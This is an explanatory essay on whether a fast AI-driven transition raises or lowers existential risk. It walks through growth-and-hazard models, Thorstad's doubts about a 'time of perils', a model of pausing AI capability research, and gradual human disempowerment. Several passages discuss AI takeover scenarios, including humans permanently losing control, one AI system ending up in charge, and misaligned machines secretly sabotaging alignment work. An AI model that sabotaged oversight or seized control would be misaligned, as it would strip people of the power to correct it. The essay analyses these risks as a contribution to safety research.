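MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. This would make it harder for one group to get far ahead of the rest. But wide access to the best AI would also give more help to anyone who wanted to design a virus, so a policy that reduces one of these dangers can increase another.

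### Can AI help institutions decide?

Governments, like laboratories and armies, could use AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine forecasting systems with long public track records, and AI advisers that predict a policy's effects before anyone adopts it. They mention an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20% for a couple of months. They also worry that anyone could use tireless AI persuaders to support a falsehood.

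Better advice helps only if somebody with authority acts on it. Even with a perfect forecast of the vaccine's benefits, lawmakers would have had to change the rules in advance to shorten the Food and Drug Administration's notice period. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to remove obstacles to using AI before they urgently need it.

They also argue that people can't leave every problem to aligned superintelligent machines. Some dangers will arrive before such machines do, and some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only beforehand, presumably because a country that already knows it will win has little reason to sign.

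### If people set the pace

All of this assumes that inventions come into use quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving fast but think that the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want reforms to shorten such delays, but reforms also take time. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the use of AI in safety-critical work lags decades behind its invention.

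Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. Newer models may do better, and the group plans to repeat the tests. MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation depends on machines matching human researchers, which could take longer than their trends suggest if the gap persists.

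On this view the transition might take fifty years rather than ten. But slow adoption could hold back defence more than attack, because hospitals have to follow rules that terrorists ignore, and a frightened government may buy weapons faster than it approves vaccines. Kapoor and colleagues consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience has the advantage that nobody has to predict which attack will come first.

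A longer transition gives institutions more time to adapt but also exposes people to its continuing dangers for longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that poor preparation adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard of a ten-year transition, and that this amount halves each time the transition's length doubles. Continuing dangers, such as existing weapons and badly controlled machines, add another 0.003 every year. The chance of catastrophe is then 12.2% for a ten-year transition, 10.4% for twenty years and 13.5% for forty, so twenty years is the safest of the three. If the continuing dangers added only 0.001 a year, forty years would be the safest.

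The benefit also depends on whether people use the time. PHP's developers had two years' warning of the flaw but did little until somebody showed them how to exploit it. The EU's AI Act, a broad law on the development and use of AI, has a more mixed record. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). But an amendment that took effect in July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI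 Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models a little over five years after the proposal. At ten times the present pace of invention, more than fifty years' worth of new technology would have appeared in that time. The postponement could mean that the EU can't keep up even at today's pace, or that it can correct a timetable that was too ambitious. Either way, the delayed duties mostly concern harms such as unfair hiring and unsafe products, which people can usually put right later.

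The powers over general-purpose models are more relevant to existential risk, because an official who can inspect a model might discover that it helps people make weapons. But these powers are only four months old, and the Act exempts military AI, which matters most for wars and coups. Nobody knows yet whether the threat of a fine of 3% of turnover would restrain a company that believed it was about to win the AI race.

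## Does faster technological progress raise or lower the total risk?

Institutions may not adapt in time to fast technological change, but slower change exposes people to existing dangers for longer. In the December 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that this longer exposure usually matters more, so faster progress typically lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself, even if it makes the next few decades riskier. If they are right, a high yearly risk during a fast transition would be poor evidence that moving fast was a mistake.

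Aschenbrenner's first draft dates from 2019, and the model has changed a good deal since then. In a December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the conclusion more cautiously, writing in the abstract that the growth rate that minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". This allows that progress could be too fast.

### Crossing a dangerous stretch of technology

In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. This single number represents everything people know how to do, so one level might include the ability both to engineer viruses and to make vaccines quickly. The hazard rate at that level, δ(A), reflects the balance between the two. Technology always advances in this model, so civilisation passes through each level once.

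That makes it possible to add up the risk level by level instead of year by year. The time civilisation spends on a small step dA is dA divided by the speed of progress, dA/dt, so

cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

If the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology, and not on how fast it advances, then doubling the speed of progress halves the time civilisation spends at each level and roughly halves the risk there. Suppose a dangerous range of technology levels carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk is 18% if civilisation takes 40 years to cross that range, and 9.5% if it takes 20.

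This holds even while technology is becoming more dangerous. Suppose the world suddenly jumped ten years ahead. People would skip ten years of risk, and every later year would be just as dangerous as before but would come sooner. The jump might still understandably seem like a disaster to them, because the year they arrived in could be riskier than the one they left.

But the speed-up has to last until the danger has passed. Suppose the band has two twenty-year halves, and the first carries a risk of 0.25% a year and the second 0.75%. The total risk is again 18%. If people get through the first half in ten years but a bottleneck keeps the end date the same, they spend thirty years in the riskier second half and the total rises to 22%.

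The argument also requires the cumulative risk to be finite. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain, whatever the speed of progress. A catastrophe is also certain if the hazard falls too slowly, for example in proportion to 1/t, because the cumulative risk still grows without limit. A permanent acceleration can sometimes fix this. Suppose the hazard halves whenever technology doubles. Technology that grows in proportion to time then produces the 1/t hazard, but technology that grows with the square of time keeps the cumulative risk finite, which leaves some chance of lasting survival.

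Stopping technological progress is the worst choice in this model, because it keeps the hazard at its present level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine an event that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly risk may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the past century again. If such resets kept happening, one of the repeated centuries would presumably end in catastrophe.

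### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Nothing so far gives any reason to think that advanced technology will be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. The planner lets people consume a share x of what technology makes possible, so consumption is A times x. The sacrifice can take the form of spending, for example on detecting pandemics, or of bans on risky ways of producing things. The hazard rate is now

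δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where δ̄ sets the overall scale, α measures how quickly technology adds danger if policy stays the same, and β measures how strongly restraint reduces it. The paper assumes that β is greater than both α and 1. In its simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard if x does not change. If people instead keep their consumption where it was, x halves, which divides the hazard by four. The net effect is that the hazard halves. If β were smaller than α, even devoting all growth to safety would not stop the hazard from rising.

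A richer society has reason to choose more restraint, because extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot and they have more to lose if civilisation ends. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Doubling everyone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it by about 65% if γ is 1.5.

A poor society adopts each risky technology as it arrives, because it values the growth more than a small reduction in risk. The hazard therefore rises. Eventually people are rich enough to accept some sacrifice for safety, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this change a "pivot to safety". In the model, the hazard then starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists see in pollution, which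 grows as countries industrialise and shrinks once they can afford to clean up.

Faster growth makes this shift happen sooner. It can also make policy stricter before anyone is richer, because a planner who expects a better future has more reason to protect it now.

Whether the hazard falls fast enough for civilisation to have a chance of surviving indefinitely depends on γ. The best policy balances the benefit of 1% more consumption against the harm from the extra risk it brings, which depends on the hazard rate multiplied by the value of civilisation's future. When γ is above 1, the benefit shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of the future levels off. The hazard must therefore shrink too, and civilisation has some chance of surviving indefinitely. When γ is below 1, the benefit and the value of the future grow together, so the hazard settles at a constant level and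 catastrophe is certain eventually. Catastrophe is also certain when γ is exactly 1, because the hazard falls only as fast as 1/t.

The result holds at any discount rate, which is the rate at which the planner gives less weight to later benefits. It therefore holds even if the planner cares little about distant generations.

In the paper's simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year, and the discount rate is also 2%. The first year can be read as 1949. The hazard is about 0.1% a year now and peaks in roughly 2049. The chance of surviving all the risk from 2024 onwards is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by only 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the numbers partly to match a published estimate of today's risk and partly to make the curve easy to see, so the date of the peak is not a forecast.

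On the paper's figures, the annual hazard peaks around the middle of this century, but about nine tenths of the total risk comes after the peak. A 65% chance of survival corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43, of which only about 0.035 comes before the peak. Most of the risk comes later because the hazard rises by 2% a year but in the long run falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve.

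It is uncertain how much of this applies to the real world. Macroeconomists' estimates of γ are usually above 1, but they come from economies where people are a few times richer than their grandparents. The model's conclusion depends on the same pattern holding however rich people become. There is also little direct evidence that people buy more of this kind of safety as they get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, about a millionth of world output. They reasonably reply that this leaves out the cost of regulation and of safety measures with several purposes, and that three hundred years ago nobody spent anything on preventing man-made extinction.

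A more serious problem is that the total risk stays finite only if technology keeps improving quickly forever. With the simulation's numbers, even growth with the fourth power of time would be too slow. If progress eventually runs into physical limits, as growth in the economy must, the hazard stops falling at some level above zero. The wealth effect could still make that level very low, perhaps low enough for a million safe years, but lasting safety would no longer follow from the model.

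### When invention itself is the danger

Faster progress lowers total risk in these models because all the risk is state risk, which builds up the longer we stay in a dangerous state. But some dangers come from invention itself. In Chad Jones's "Russian roulette" model, each advance is like another pull of the trigger. Bostrom similarly compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a few deadly ones.

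The speed of invention does not change the total risk from a given number of inventions. If five inventions each carry a 4% chance of catastrophe, the total is about 18%, whether they arrive over five years or fifty. People can reduce that total only by making each invention safer or by making fewer of them. Stopping after three would lower it to about 11.5%, and in Jones's model a planner with γ above 1 does eventually stop. Complete stagnation can therefore be the safest path when all the risk is step risk, although it is fatal when all the risk is state risk.

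Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover both cases by multiplying the hazard by the speed of development raised to a power, ζ (zeta). When ζ is 0, all the risk is state risk. When ζ is 1, the yearly hazard rises exactly in proportion to speed, as in Russian roulette. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time, so it multiplies the cumulative risk by 2^(ζ−1). Here is what happens to the dangerous band that takes 40 years to cross at 0.5% a year, if policy does not change:

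| ζ | Total risk at twice the speed | Total risk at ten times the speed | Yearly hazard at ten times the speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 13.2% | 6.1% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 18.1% | 18.1% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 24.6% | 46.9% | 16% |
| 2 | 33.0% | 86.5% | 50% |

If ζ is 0.5, making progress ten times as fast triples the yearly hazard but cuts the total risk from 18% to 6%. If ζ is 2, the same speedup makes disaster nearly certain. Nobody has measured ζ, and it probably differs between technologies.

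There are reasons to think it could exceed 1 for advanced AI. The Russian roulette analogy assumes that the risk from each experiment does not depend on how long people have had to study the technology. If developers need a year to learn from one generation of machines, and the next arrives after a month, each new generation is more dangerous than it would have been at a slower pace. Several emergencies at once may also overwhelm people who could have handled them one at a time. On the other hand, some precautions protect against many experiments at the same time, so a burst of invention would take fewer resources to guard against than the same inventions spread over decades.

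With a planner, once society is making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 if β is 2 and γ is 1.5. This threshold is above 1 because faster development makes safety more urgent, so the planner imposes more restraint. Before society begins making sacrifices, the threshold is still 1.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against reading too much into this result, since the formula overstates how far one safety measure can cover several experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses protects against every laboratory at once, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. The result also requires policy to tighten as soon as progress speeds up, which is hard to believe of a ten-year transition given the slow responses described in the previous section.

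Real technologies carry both state risk and step risk. According to a passage from the 2025 revision, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, there may be a safest speed, beyond which going faster adds risk, if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. But that speed is still above zero as long as existing technology carries any state risk, because standing still would mean living with that risk forever.

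Suppose, using invented numbers, that at today's speed a stretch of technology carries a cumulative state risk of 0.2 and a cumulative step risk of 0.05, and that ζ is 2 for the step risk. The chance of catastrophe is 35% at half today's speed, 22% at today's speed, 18% at twice that speed and 41% at ten times that speed. Doubling the speed is safest. 2PM concludes from the paper that risk must be "outrun". In this example, speeding up reduces the risk until the speed has doubled, but going ten times as fast makes catastrophe almost twice as likely as it is at today's speed.

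### Safety measures that do not speed up

Acceleration can also raise the total when all the risk is state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. The hazard rate is A times x, where A is the level of technology and x is a factor that shrinks as the world gets safer. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, and x falls as (1 + t)^−2 regardless of technology, so the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2).

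If k is 0.5, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of lasting survival is e^−2, or about 13.5%. If k is 1.5, the hazard still falls towards zero, but so slowly that the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. If technology stood still, the chance would be 37%, the best of the three. In this model, risk falls as time passes and technology only increases it, so stagnation is safer than growth, the reverse of what the simplest model implies.

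This is a mathematical version of the worry about slow institutions. Technological progress brings some protections, such as better vaccines and faster disease detection. Others seem to take years, whatever the state of technology. Rival governments may learn to trust each other only after a long record of keeping agreements, and people may discover a machine's faults only by working with it for a while. The case for faster progress weakens the more safety depends on these slower protections.

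### Does policy have to be good?

Thorstad doubts that we live in a time of perils, but thought an early draft of Aschenbrenner's paper offered one of the better arguments that we do. His main technical objection was that the draft treated consumption as the source of risk. People who think existential risk is high mostly blame technologies such as AI and engineered viruses. Technology also contributes to safety work, which consumption does not, so the draft's results may not hold if the risk comes from technology.

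Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that they believe the current model is robust to this criticism. That seems at least partly right, because the hazard now rises with technology itself unless policy becomes stricter.

The reply is less effective against Thorstad's worry that safety research can be dangerous too. For example, anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth may also be able to deflect one towards it. The new model rules out a world where such cases are widespread by assuming that β is greater than α, which means that a society can always make itself safer by spending its growth on safety.

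Thorstad's objection that real policy is far from the best possible seems the most serious. Protection from extinction benefits everyone, so each country would rather let others pay for it. A country with 5% of the world's population that cared only about its own people would undervalue worldwide safety by a factor of twenty. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could make acceleration less beneficial or even harmful. But their model has a single planner, who can be impatient, and so it leaves out the distrust among some two hundred governments. If existential risk is high today mainly because countries fail to cooperate, rather than because safety costs too much, then getting richer may not lower it much.

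They reply that even imperfect policy will produce some of the benefit, provided it eventually weighs consumption against safety in roughly the right way. Slower progress would be safer only if policy failed severely and lastingly. Their model does imply this, but severe failures such as wars and arms races have a long history.

In a machine-run economy, machines might make the planner's choices. If their values became fixed before anyone realised that growth was adding to the risk, as Growiec and Prettner warn, the shift to safety might never happen. The wealth effect also works only if the people who set policy share in the wealth. If most people lost their wages and political influence, the economy could become vastly richer while those able to spend more on safety had no wish to do so.

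### Why speeding up AI alone is different

*AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, please!*, uses the paper to argue for speeding up AI. It argues that if developing safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to the risks. It ends by suggesting that slowing AI may be the biggest risk.

This does not follow from the model, because A stands for technology as a whole. Speeding up A brings forward defences as much as weapons, and alignment research as much as more capable machines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the result does not cover speeding up some technologies without the others. They add that encouraging vaccine research while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research would.

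A defender of the article could answer that AI is unusual because it speeds up research in every other field, so faster progress in AI would nearly amount to faster progress in all technology. This is partly right, but some fields would speed up much more than others. The dangers of AI itself would also come first, since people would have to build powerful machines before those machines could help with anything else.

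*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) applies the same way of adding up risk to AI alone. In the economist Gan's model, a company divides its computing power between serving customers, research that makes its AI systems more capable, and safety research. State risk comes from operating an AI system of a given ability, and step risk comes from building a stronger one. Safety knowledge lowers both, but it accumulates only as fast as people and machines can do the research. Slowing down therefore gives safety knowledge more time to build up, a benefit that is missing from the simplest model.

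Gan's main scenario starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Its central numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, this progress takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing the same progress to 30 months by giving capability research less computing power raises the risk by about five percentage points. If safety research works as well as Gan assumes, pausing capability research for the first twelve months and moving its computing power to safety research lowers the risk to 15%.

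Those percentages follow from one group's judgements, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. But the result is about 80% or about 15% depending on what people do with the time. In the same scenario, a pause near the end does more harm than good, because the machines already in operation are dangerous and little of the danger still lies ahead. Gan also finds that a pause can work even if safety research achieves nothing, because computing power keeps growing while the company waits, so afterwards it passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. That result assumes that step risk is proportional to speed. If ζ were above 1, catching up faster could increase the risk.

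The Trammell–Aschenbrenner model is not an argument against regulating AI either. In their model, a rich society becomes safer by lowering x, and banning the use of a dangerous system is one way to do that. One of the main benefits they see in faster growth is that strict regulation arrives sooner.

### What a fast transition does to the total

Suppose the transition packs a century of technological progress into a decade. If the fast and slow routes end at the same technology, the fast one has less total risk as long as it raises the yearly hazard less than tenfold. For example, a slow century with a hazard of 0.2% a year would have a total risk of 18%. A decade at 1% a year would be five times as dangerous per year, but its total risk would be only 9.5%. At 3% a year, the decade's total risk would be 26%, higher than that of the slow century.

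MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk to be significantly higher during such a decade, but they do not say how many times higher, so their view is compatible with either outcome. The arguments about arms races and slow institutions give reasons to fear a large multiple, but they do not show that it would be more than ten.

This sum compares a fast transition with a slow one, not with the periods before and after it. A fast transition with a 9.5% risk could be safer than a slow one and still far more dangerous than the eighty years before it. The model therefore weakens the inference from a high yearly hazard to a high total risk, but it doesn't show which period has the highest total.

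Faster progress also brings the period after the transition sooner, which is an advantage only if that period is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that when γ is below 1, acceleration can shorten civilisation's expected lifespan because a higher permanent hazard begins earlier. If the annual risk of catastrophe stayed at 0.1% with today's technology and 0.5% in a machine-run economy, a catastrophe would eventually be certain in either case, but the expected wait would be 1,000 years with today's technology and 200 years in the machine-run economy. The risk over the first five centuries would be 39% and 92% respectively.

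## Does the danger fall once machines do most of the work?

Many people who fear the transition expect the world to be far safer once it is over. Their view is a version of the time of perils hypothesis, named after a passage by Sagan quoted in *High risk, low reward*. Sagan imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science and quickly creating "world-altering contrivances". Some limit their use of these inventions and survive, while others perish. Parfit's related idea, the hinge of history, is that we live at an especially influential time. Ord treats humanity as a single agent in its infancy, which could reach a safer adulthood by acquiring virtues such as patience and prudence.

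The researcher Carl Shulman gives more concrete reasons to expect safety. He thinks it "quite likely", as the research organisation Rethink Priorities quotes him, that the rate of existential catastrophe will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. His reasons are:

- Wealth and better technology would protect people from natural disasters.
- Cheap sensors everywhere would detect new diseases, and barriers and sterilisation would stop them spreading.
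- Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war would have the technology to survive a nuclear winter.
- Small local supply chains could regrow after a disaster.
- Settlements in space would survive a disaster on Earth.
- Aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI.
- Machines could enforce agreements, such as a ban on weapons of mass destruction, for billions of years.

Cheap machine labour would help with several of these measures. An economy full of robots might easily put ultraviolet lamps in every building, which would be an enormous job for people. Lasting enforcement matters most in the very long run, because it could stop new dangers from building up, whereas most of the other measures protect people only from dangers somebody has foreseen.

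Shulman also expects the world to keep changing until it settles into a stable arrangement. If so, the total risk after the transition could be limited even though that period has no end. Suppose each century brings a 10% chance of reaching lasting safety and a 5% chance of catastrophe. Civilisation then has a two in three chance of ending up safe. But the stable arrangement could also be a bad one, because machines that could enforce a treaty for billions of years could also keep a dictatorship in place that long.

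### How low the risk must fall, and how soon

A simple model by Ord, which Thorstad adopts and extends, shows how much the value of surviving this century depends on the risk in later ones. Suppose that every century has the same value, v, and the same risk, r, of a catastrophe that ends everything. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

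At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. Their chance of surviving the century rises by f·r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, or v/r in total. The gain is therefore f·r × v/r = f·v, whatever r is. Halving the risk gains half a century's worth of value whether the risk was 20% or 2%, because a higher risk makes the same fractional cut save more percentage points but also makes the future proportionally less valuable.

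Even a large and permanent improvement may not make the future very long. Cutting the risk in every century by 90%, from 20% to 2%, raises the value of the future from 4v to 49v. That is a big gain, but far less than the value of the millions of centuries some writers hope for.

The time of perils hypothesis changes the result. Let the risk be 20% this century and r′ in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth v/r′, so removing its risk completely gains 0.2·v/r′:

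| Later risk per century (r′) | Gain from removing this century's risk | Time for the later risk to add up to 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | v | 100 years |
| 1% | 20v | About 2,200 years |
| 0.1% | 200v | About 22,000 years |
| 0.01% | 2,000v | About 220,000 years |

The last column is the one to use for comparing periods. If the transition carried a 20% risk and the later risk were 1% a century, the total later risk would exceed the transition's after about 2,200 years. For the transition to remain riskier than the million years after it, the later risk would have to be below about 0.002% a century.

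The danger also has to pass soon. Thorstad calculates the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming the risk later falls to 0.01% per century. The gain is 160v if the 20% risk lasts for two centuries, 27v if it lasts for ten, and only 0.1v if it lasts for fifty, because the chance of surviving fifty such centuries is about 1 in 70,000. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying each day for a weekend with someone who faces it for a year. The first person has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

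A transition of ten or fifty years would easily be short enough, but it remains an open question how low the risk would fall afterwards. The model's assumption that every century has the same value matters less. If the value of a century grew with the square of the number of centuries passed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would still gain only 4.5v, because few futures would last long enough to reach the more valuable centuries.

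### Why Thorstad doubts the fall

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) concluded that the hypothesis was probably false. The later paper concludes only that it is not well supported, which is easier to defend because a claim can be true even if the arguments for it are poor.

Thorstad argues that none of the usual explanations comes close to accounting for a 2,000-fold drop, from 20% to 0.01%. Wiser countries might act together, but that would make safety at most twenty times as important to a country with 5% of the world's population. Wiser governments might also be more patient, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. He also doesn't think growing wealth would be enough, for the reasons given in the previous section.

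Settling space would mainly protect people from natural disasters, and Ord puts the risk from those at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a machine able to take over the Earth. The distances between stars might offer real protection, but not for many millennia. Some writers think settling space would add to the danger by giving people more to fight over and new ways to fight.

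These objections are stronger against each explanation alone than against all of them together. If three measures cut the risk by factors of 20, 10 and 10, together they would cut it 2,000-fold, provided they worked independently. But a hostile machine or a world war might make several fail at once.

Shulman objects that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that lasting safety is unachievable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that risk later falls to 0.01% a century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. Removing this century's risk then gains about 201v, almost all of it from the 10% chance. Even with a 1% chance of safety, the gain is about 21v.

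Thorstad accepts that a small chance could be enough, but thinks even a small chance needs some argument to support it. Few quantities rise sharply, fall almost to nothing and then stay there forever. The risk might instead fall for a few centuries and rise again whenever somebody invented a new weapon. That worry is reasonable, but permanently high risk would be unusual too, since humanity survived for at least 200,000 years before it had nuclear weapons.

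A modest chance of lasting safety may be enough to make preventing extinction enormously valuable, but it is not enough to make the later period safer than the transition. With a 10% chance of lasting safety and a 90% chance of continued risk at 20% a century, the risk over the first thousand years is about 80%. Bringing it down to 20% would require about a 78% chance of lasting safety. The result also depends on how high the continued risk is. At 1% a century, it would add up to less than 10% over a thousand years.

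### Could aligned AI keep the world safe?

*High risk, low reward* sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage every risk. A footnote explains that the subject is too difficult to cover in one paper. Critics complained that this left out the argument many people find most convincing. The complaint is fair, and it matters especially here, because the later period would differ from every earlier one in having machines do the research, policing and management.

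David Bernard of Rethink Priorities filled part of this gap by dividing the case for a time of perils into 18 possible premises. Most of them concern how dangerous the world is now, whether the future would be good, or how to value it. Five concern whether AI would bring the risk down and keep it down:

1. Aligned AI is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks.
2. It also prevents anyone from building a dangerous misaligned AI.
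3. It stays aligned indefinitely.
4. Nobody with bad aims ever controls it.
5. No unknown danger arrives that people and machines fail to recognise in time.

Bernard assigns no probabilities to these premises but thinks it reasonable to give the whole case a low probability. If each of the five premises had a 95% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be a 77% chance that all five were true. At 80% each, that chance would be 33%.

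A long list of premises like this can make a conclusion look less likely than it is. One event could make several premises true. For example, a successful treaty might have well-tested machines monitor every large data centre and biology laboratory. The risk could also be low even if one premise were false. If a bad actor gained control of one AI system among thousands, the others might contain the damage. Bernard accepts that some of the 18 premises may be unnecessary.

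Bernard asks what freedoms people might have to give up so that an aligned AI could stop every misaligned one. If it had to watch everyone who owned a computer, people might refuse, and the risk would remain. If they agreed, whoever controlled the AI would have an ideal tool for running a dictatorship.

### New weapons, rival powers and drifting values

People who think existential risk is high now mostly blame new technology. Thorstad points out that technology will probably advance far beyond today's, so by their own reasoning the risk will probably rise. Machine researchers would speed up this rise. They might also end it, if there are only so many dangerous things to invent and machines discover most of them during the transition or soon after. Even then, a weapon without a good defence would remain dangerous long after its invention.

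Engineered diseases are a good test of whether the danger falls. Bernard sees two ways the danger from them could end. Defence could turn out to be easier than attack, or AI could stop people from using the weapons. Nobody yet knows whether defence will be easier, and stopping every attacker might take more surveillance than voters would accept.

Rival powers could remain dangerous too. Growiec and Prettner expect a single AI system to end up in charge, because software can be copied perfectly at almost no cost and a system with a small lead could use it to improve itself faster than its rivals. War between machine-run powers would then be impossible, but everything would depend on one system's goals. Growiec and Prettner think people would still have little power and few resources if several systems kept each other in check instead.

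A lasting balance might also break down. Growiec and Prettner note that armies already have strong reasons to take people out of their decisions. Machines react faster, and a drone without an operator has no control link for an enemy to jam. If two armies worked this way, a misunderstanding could become a war before anyone had time to intervene.

Power could also shift quickly between countries. Factories today need skilled workers nearby, which limits where investors can build them. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, argues that robot factories could go almost anywhere. If an investor starts with equal capital in two countries and reinvests all the income in the one with lower taxes, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade at a 5% annual return. At 100% a year, this takes less than a year.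 The country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined. This weakens the argument that the danger of war over shifting power arises mainly during the transition, although such shifts would become rarer once growth slowed.

Machines' aims may also move away from those of the people alive at the time, which Bernard calls "value drift", because either the machines or the people change. Machines that kept the values of 2040 forever might seem as oppressive to people in 2240 as a government of 1840 would to us. Machines that kept updating their values would avoid that problem, but somebody could then push those values in a bad direction, or the values could drift without anyone pushing them.

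A machine-run economy would also remove an old constraint on human culture. In the past, a society whose beliefs made its members unproductive tended to lose out to its neighbours. With machines doing the work, people could adopt beliefs that were terrible for them and still be as rich and as well defended as anyone else. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online, accepts this point but expects consumers' choices to provide a check, because most people strongly want to live and would spend their money accordingly.

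### When nobody needs people's work

People could also lose control of their future without a sudden jump in machines' abilities or any attempt by machines to take control. *Position*, a paper from the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, argues this and calls the process "gradual disempowerment". In its scenario, machines become better or cheaper than people at almost everything, including work, decisions, art and companionship. Each time a firm, a government or a lonely person chooses a machine over a human, people lose a little influence over the world.

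Losses of economic and political power could reinforce each other. Governments depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gives citizens some power to demand good treatment. Democracy may have spread because industrialisation gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could organise, an explanation that *Capital in the 22nd Century* credits to the economists Acemoglu and Robinson. Garfinkel has argued that if AI takes away people's economic power, they will lose their political power too. If machines did the work and taxes on their output funded the state, a government could neglect its citizens with little harm to itself. With less political influence, citizens would then find it harder to stop companies from replacing them elsewhere in the economy.

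Competition makes it hard for anyone to avoid handing decisions to machines. A firm that insisted on human managers would make decisions more slowly than its rivals and might go bankrupt. Growiec and Prettner expect this pressure to spread through the whole economy, so that people hand over even the decisions they would prefer to keep. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an online commentary on the argument, calls this the "Phase 2" problem, which arises after people have solved alignment and prevented catastrophic misuse in Phase 1.

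*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the economic step, arguing that people could lose their wages without losing their income. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and aligned machines could invest it for them. If machines did earn wages, governments could tax them. Human owners would also decide what to buy, which would give them influence over culture even if machines produced most of it. On this view, the likely result is a few people owning nearly everything, rather than nobody having any control.

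The essay also argues that the most powerful people are unlikely to lose control by accident. A few dozen people might run the leading governments and AI companies. If alignment worked, they could ask truthful, extremely capable AI advisers whether their course would lead to them losing power, and such a small group could probably agree to change it. The essay estimates that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

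Misalignment that is mild enough to go unnoticed but bad enough to cause a slow catastrophe may not last either. Millions of capable machines would work on alignment for years while people gradually lost influence. If the machines were fairly well aligned, they would probably make progress, and each improvement would help with the next. If they were secretly sabotaging the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

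These are good objections to the claim that everyone would lose power, but they are much less reassuring for people who own no capital. About 25% of Americans have no wealth or more debts than assets, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, and a house may not gain much value in a robot economy. The owners of machines could support everyone else but would no longer need to.

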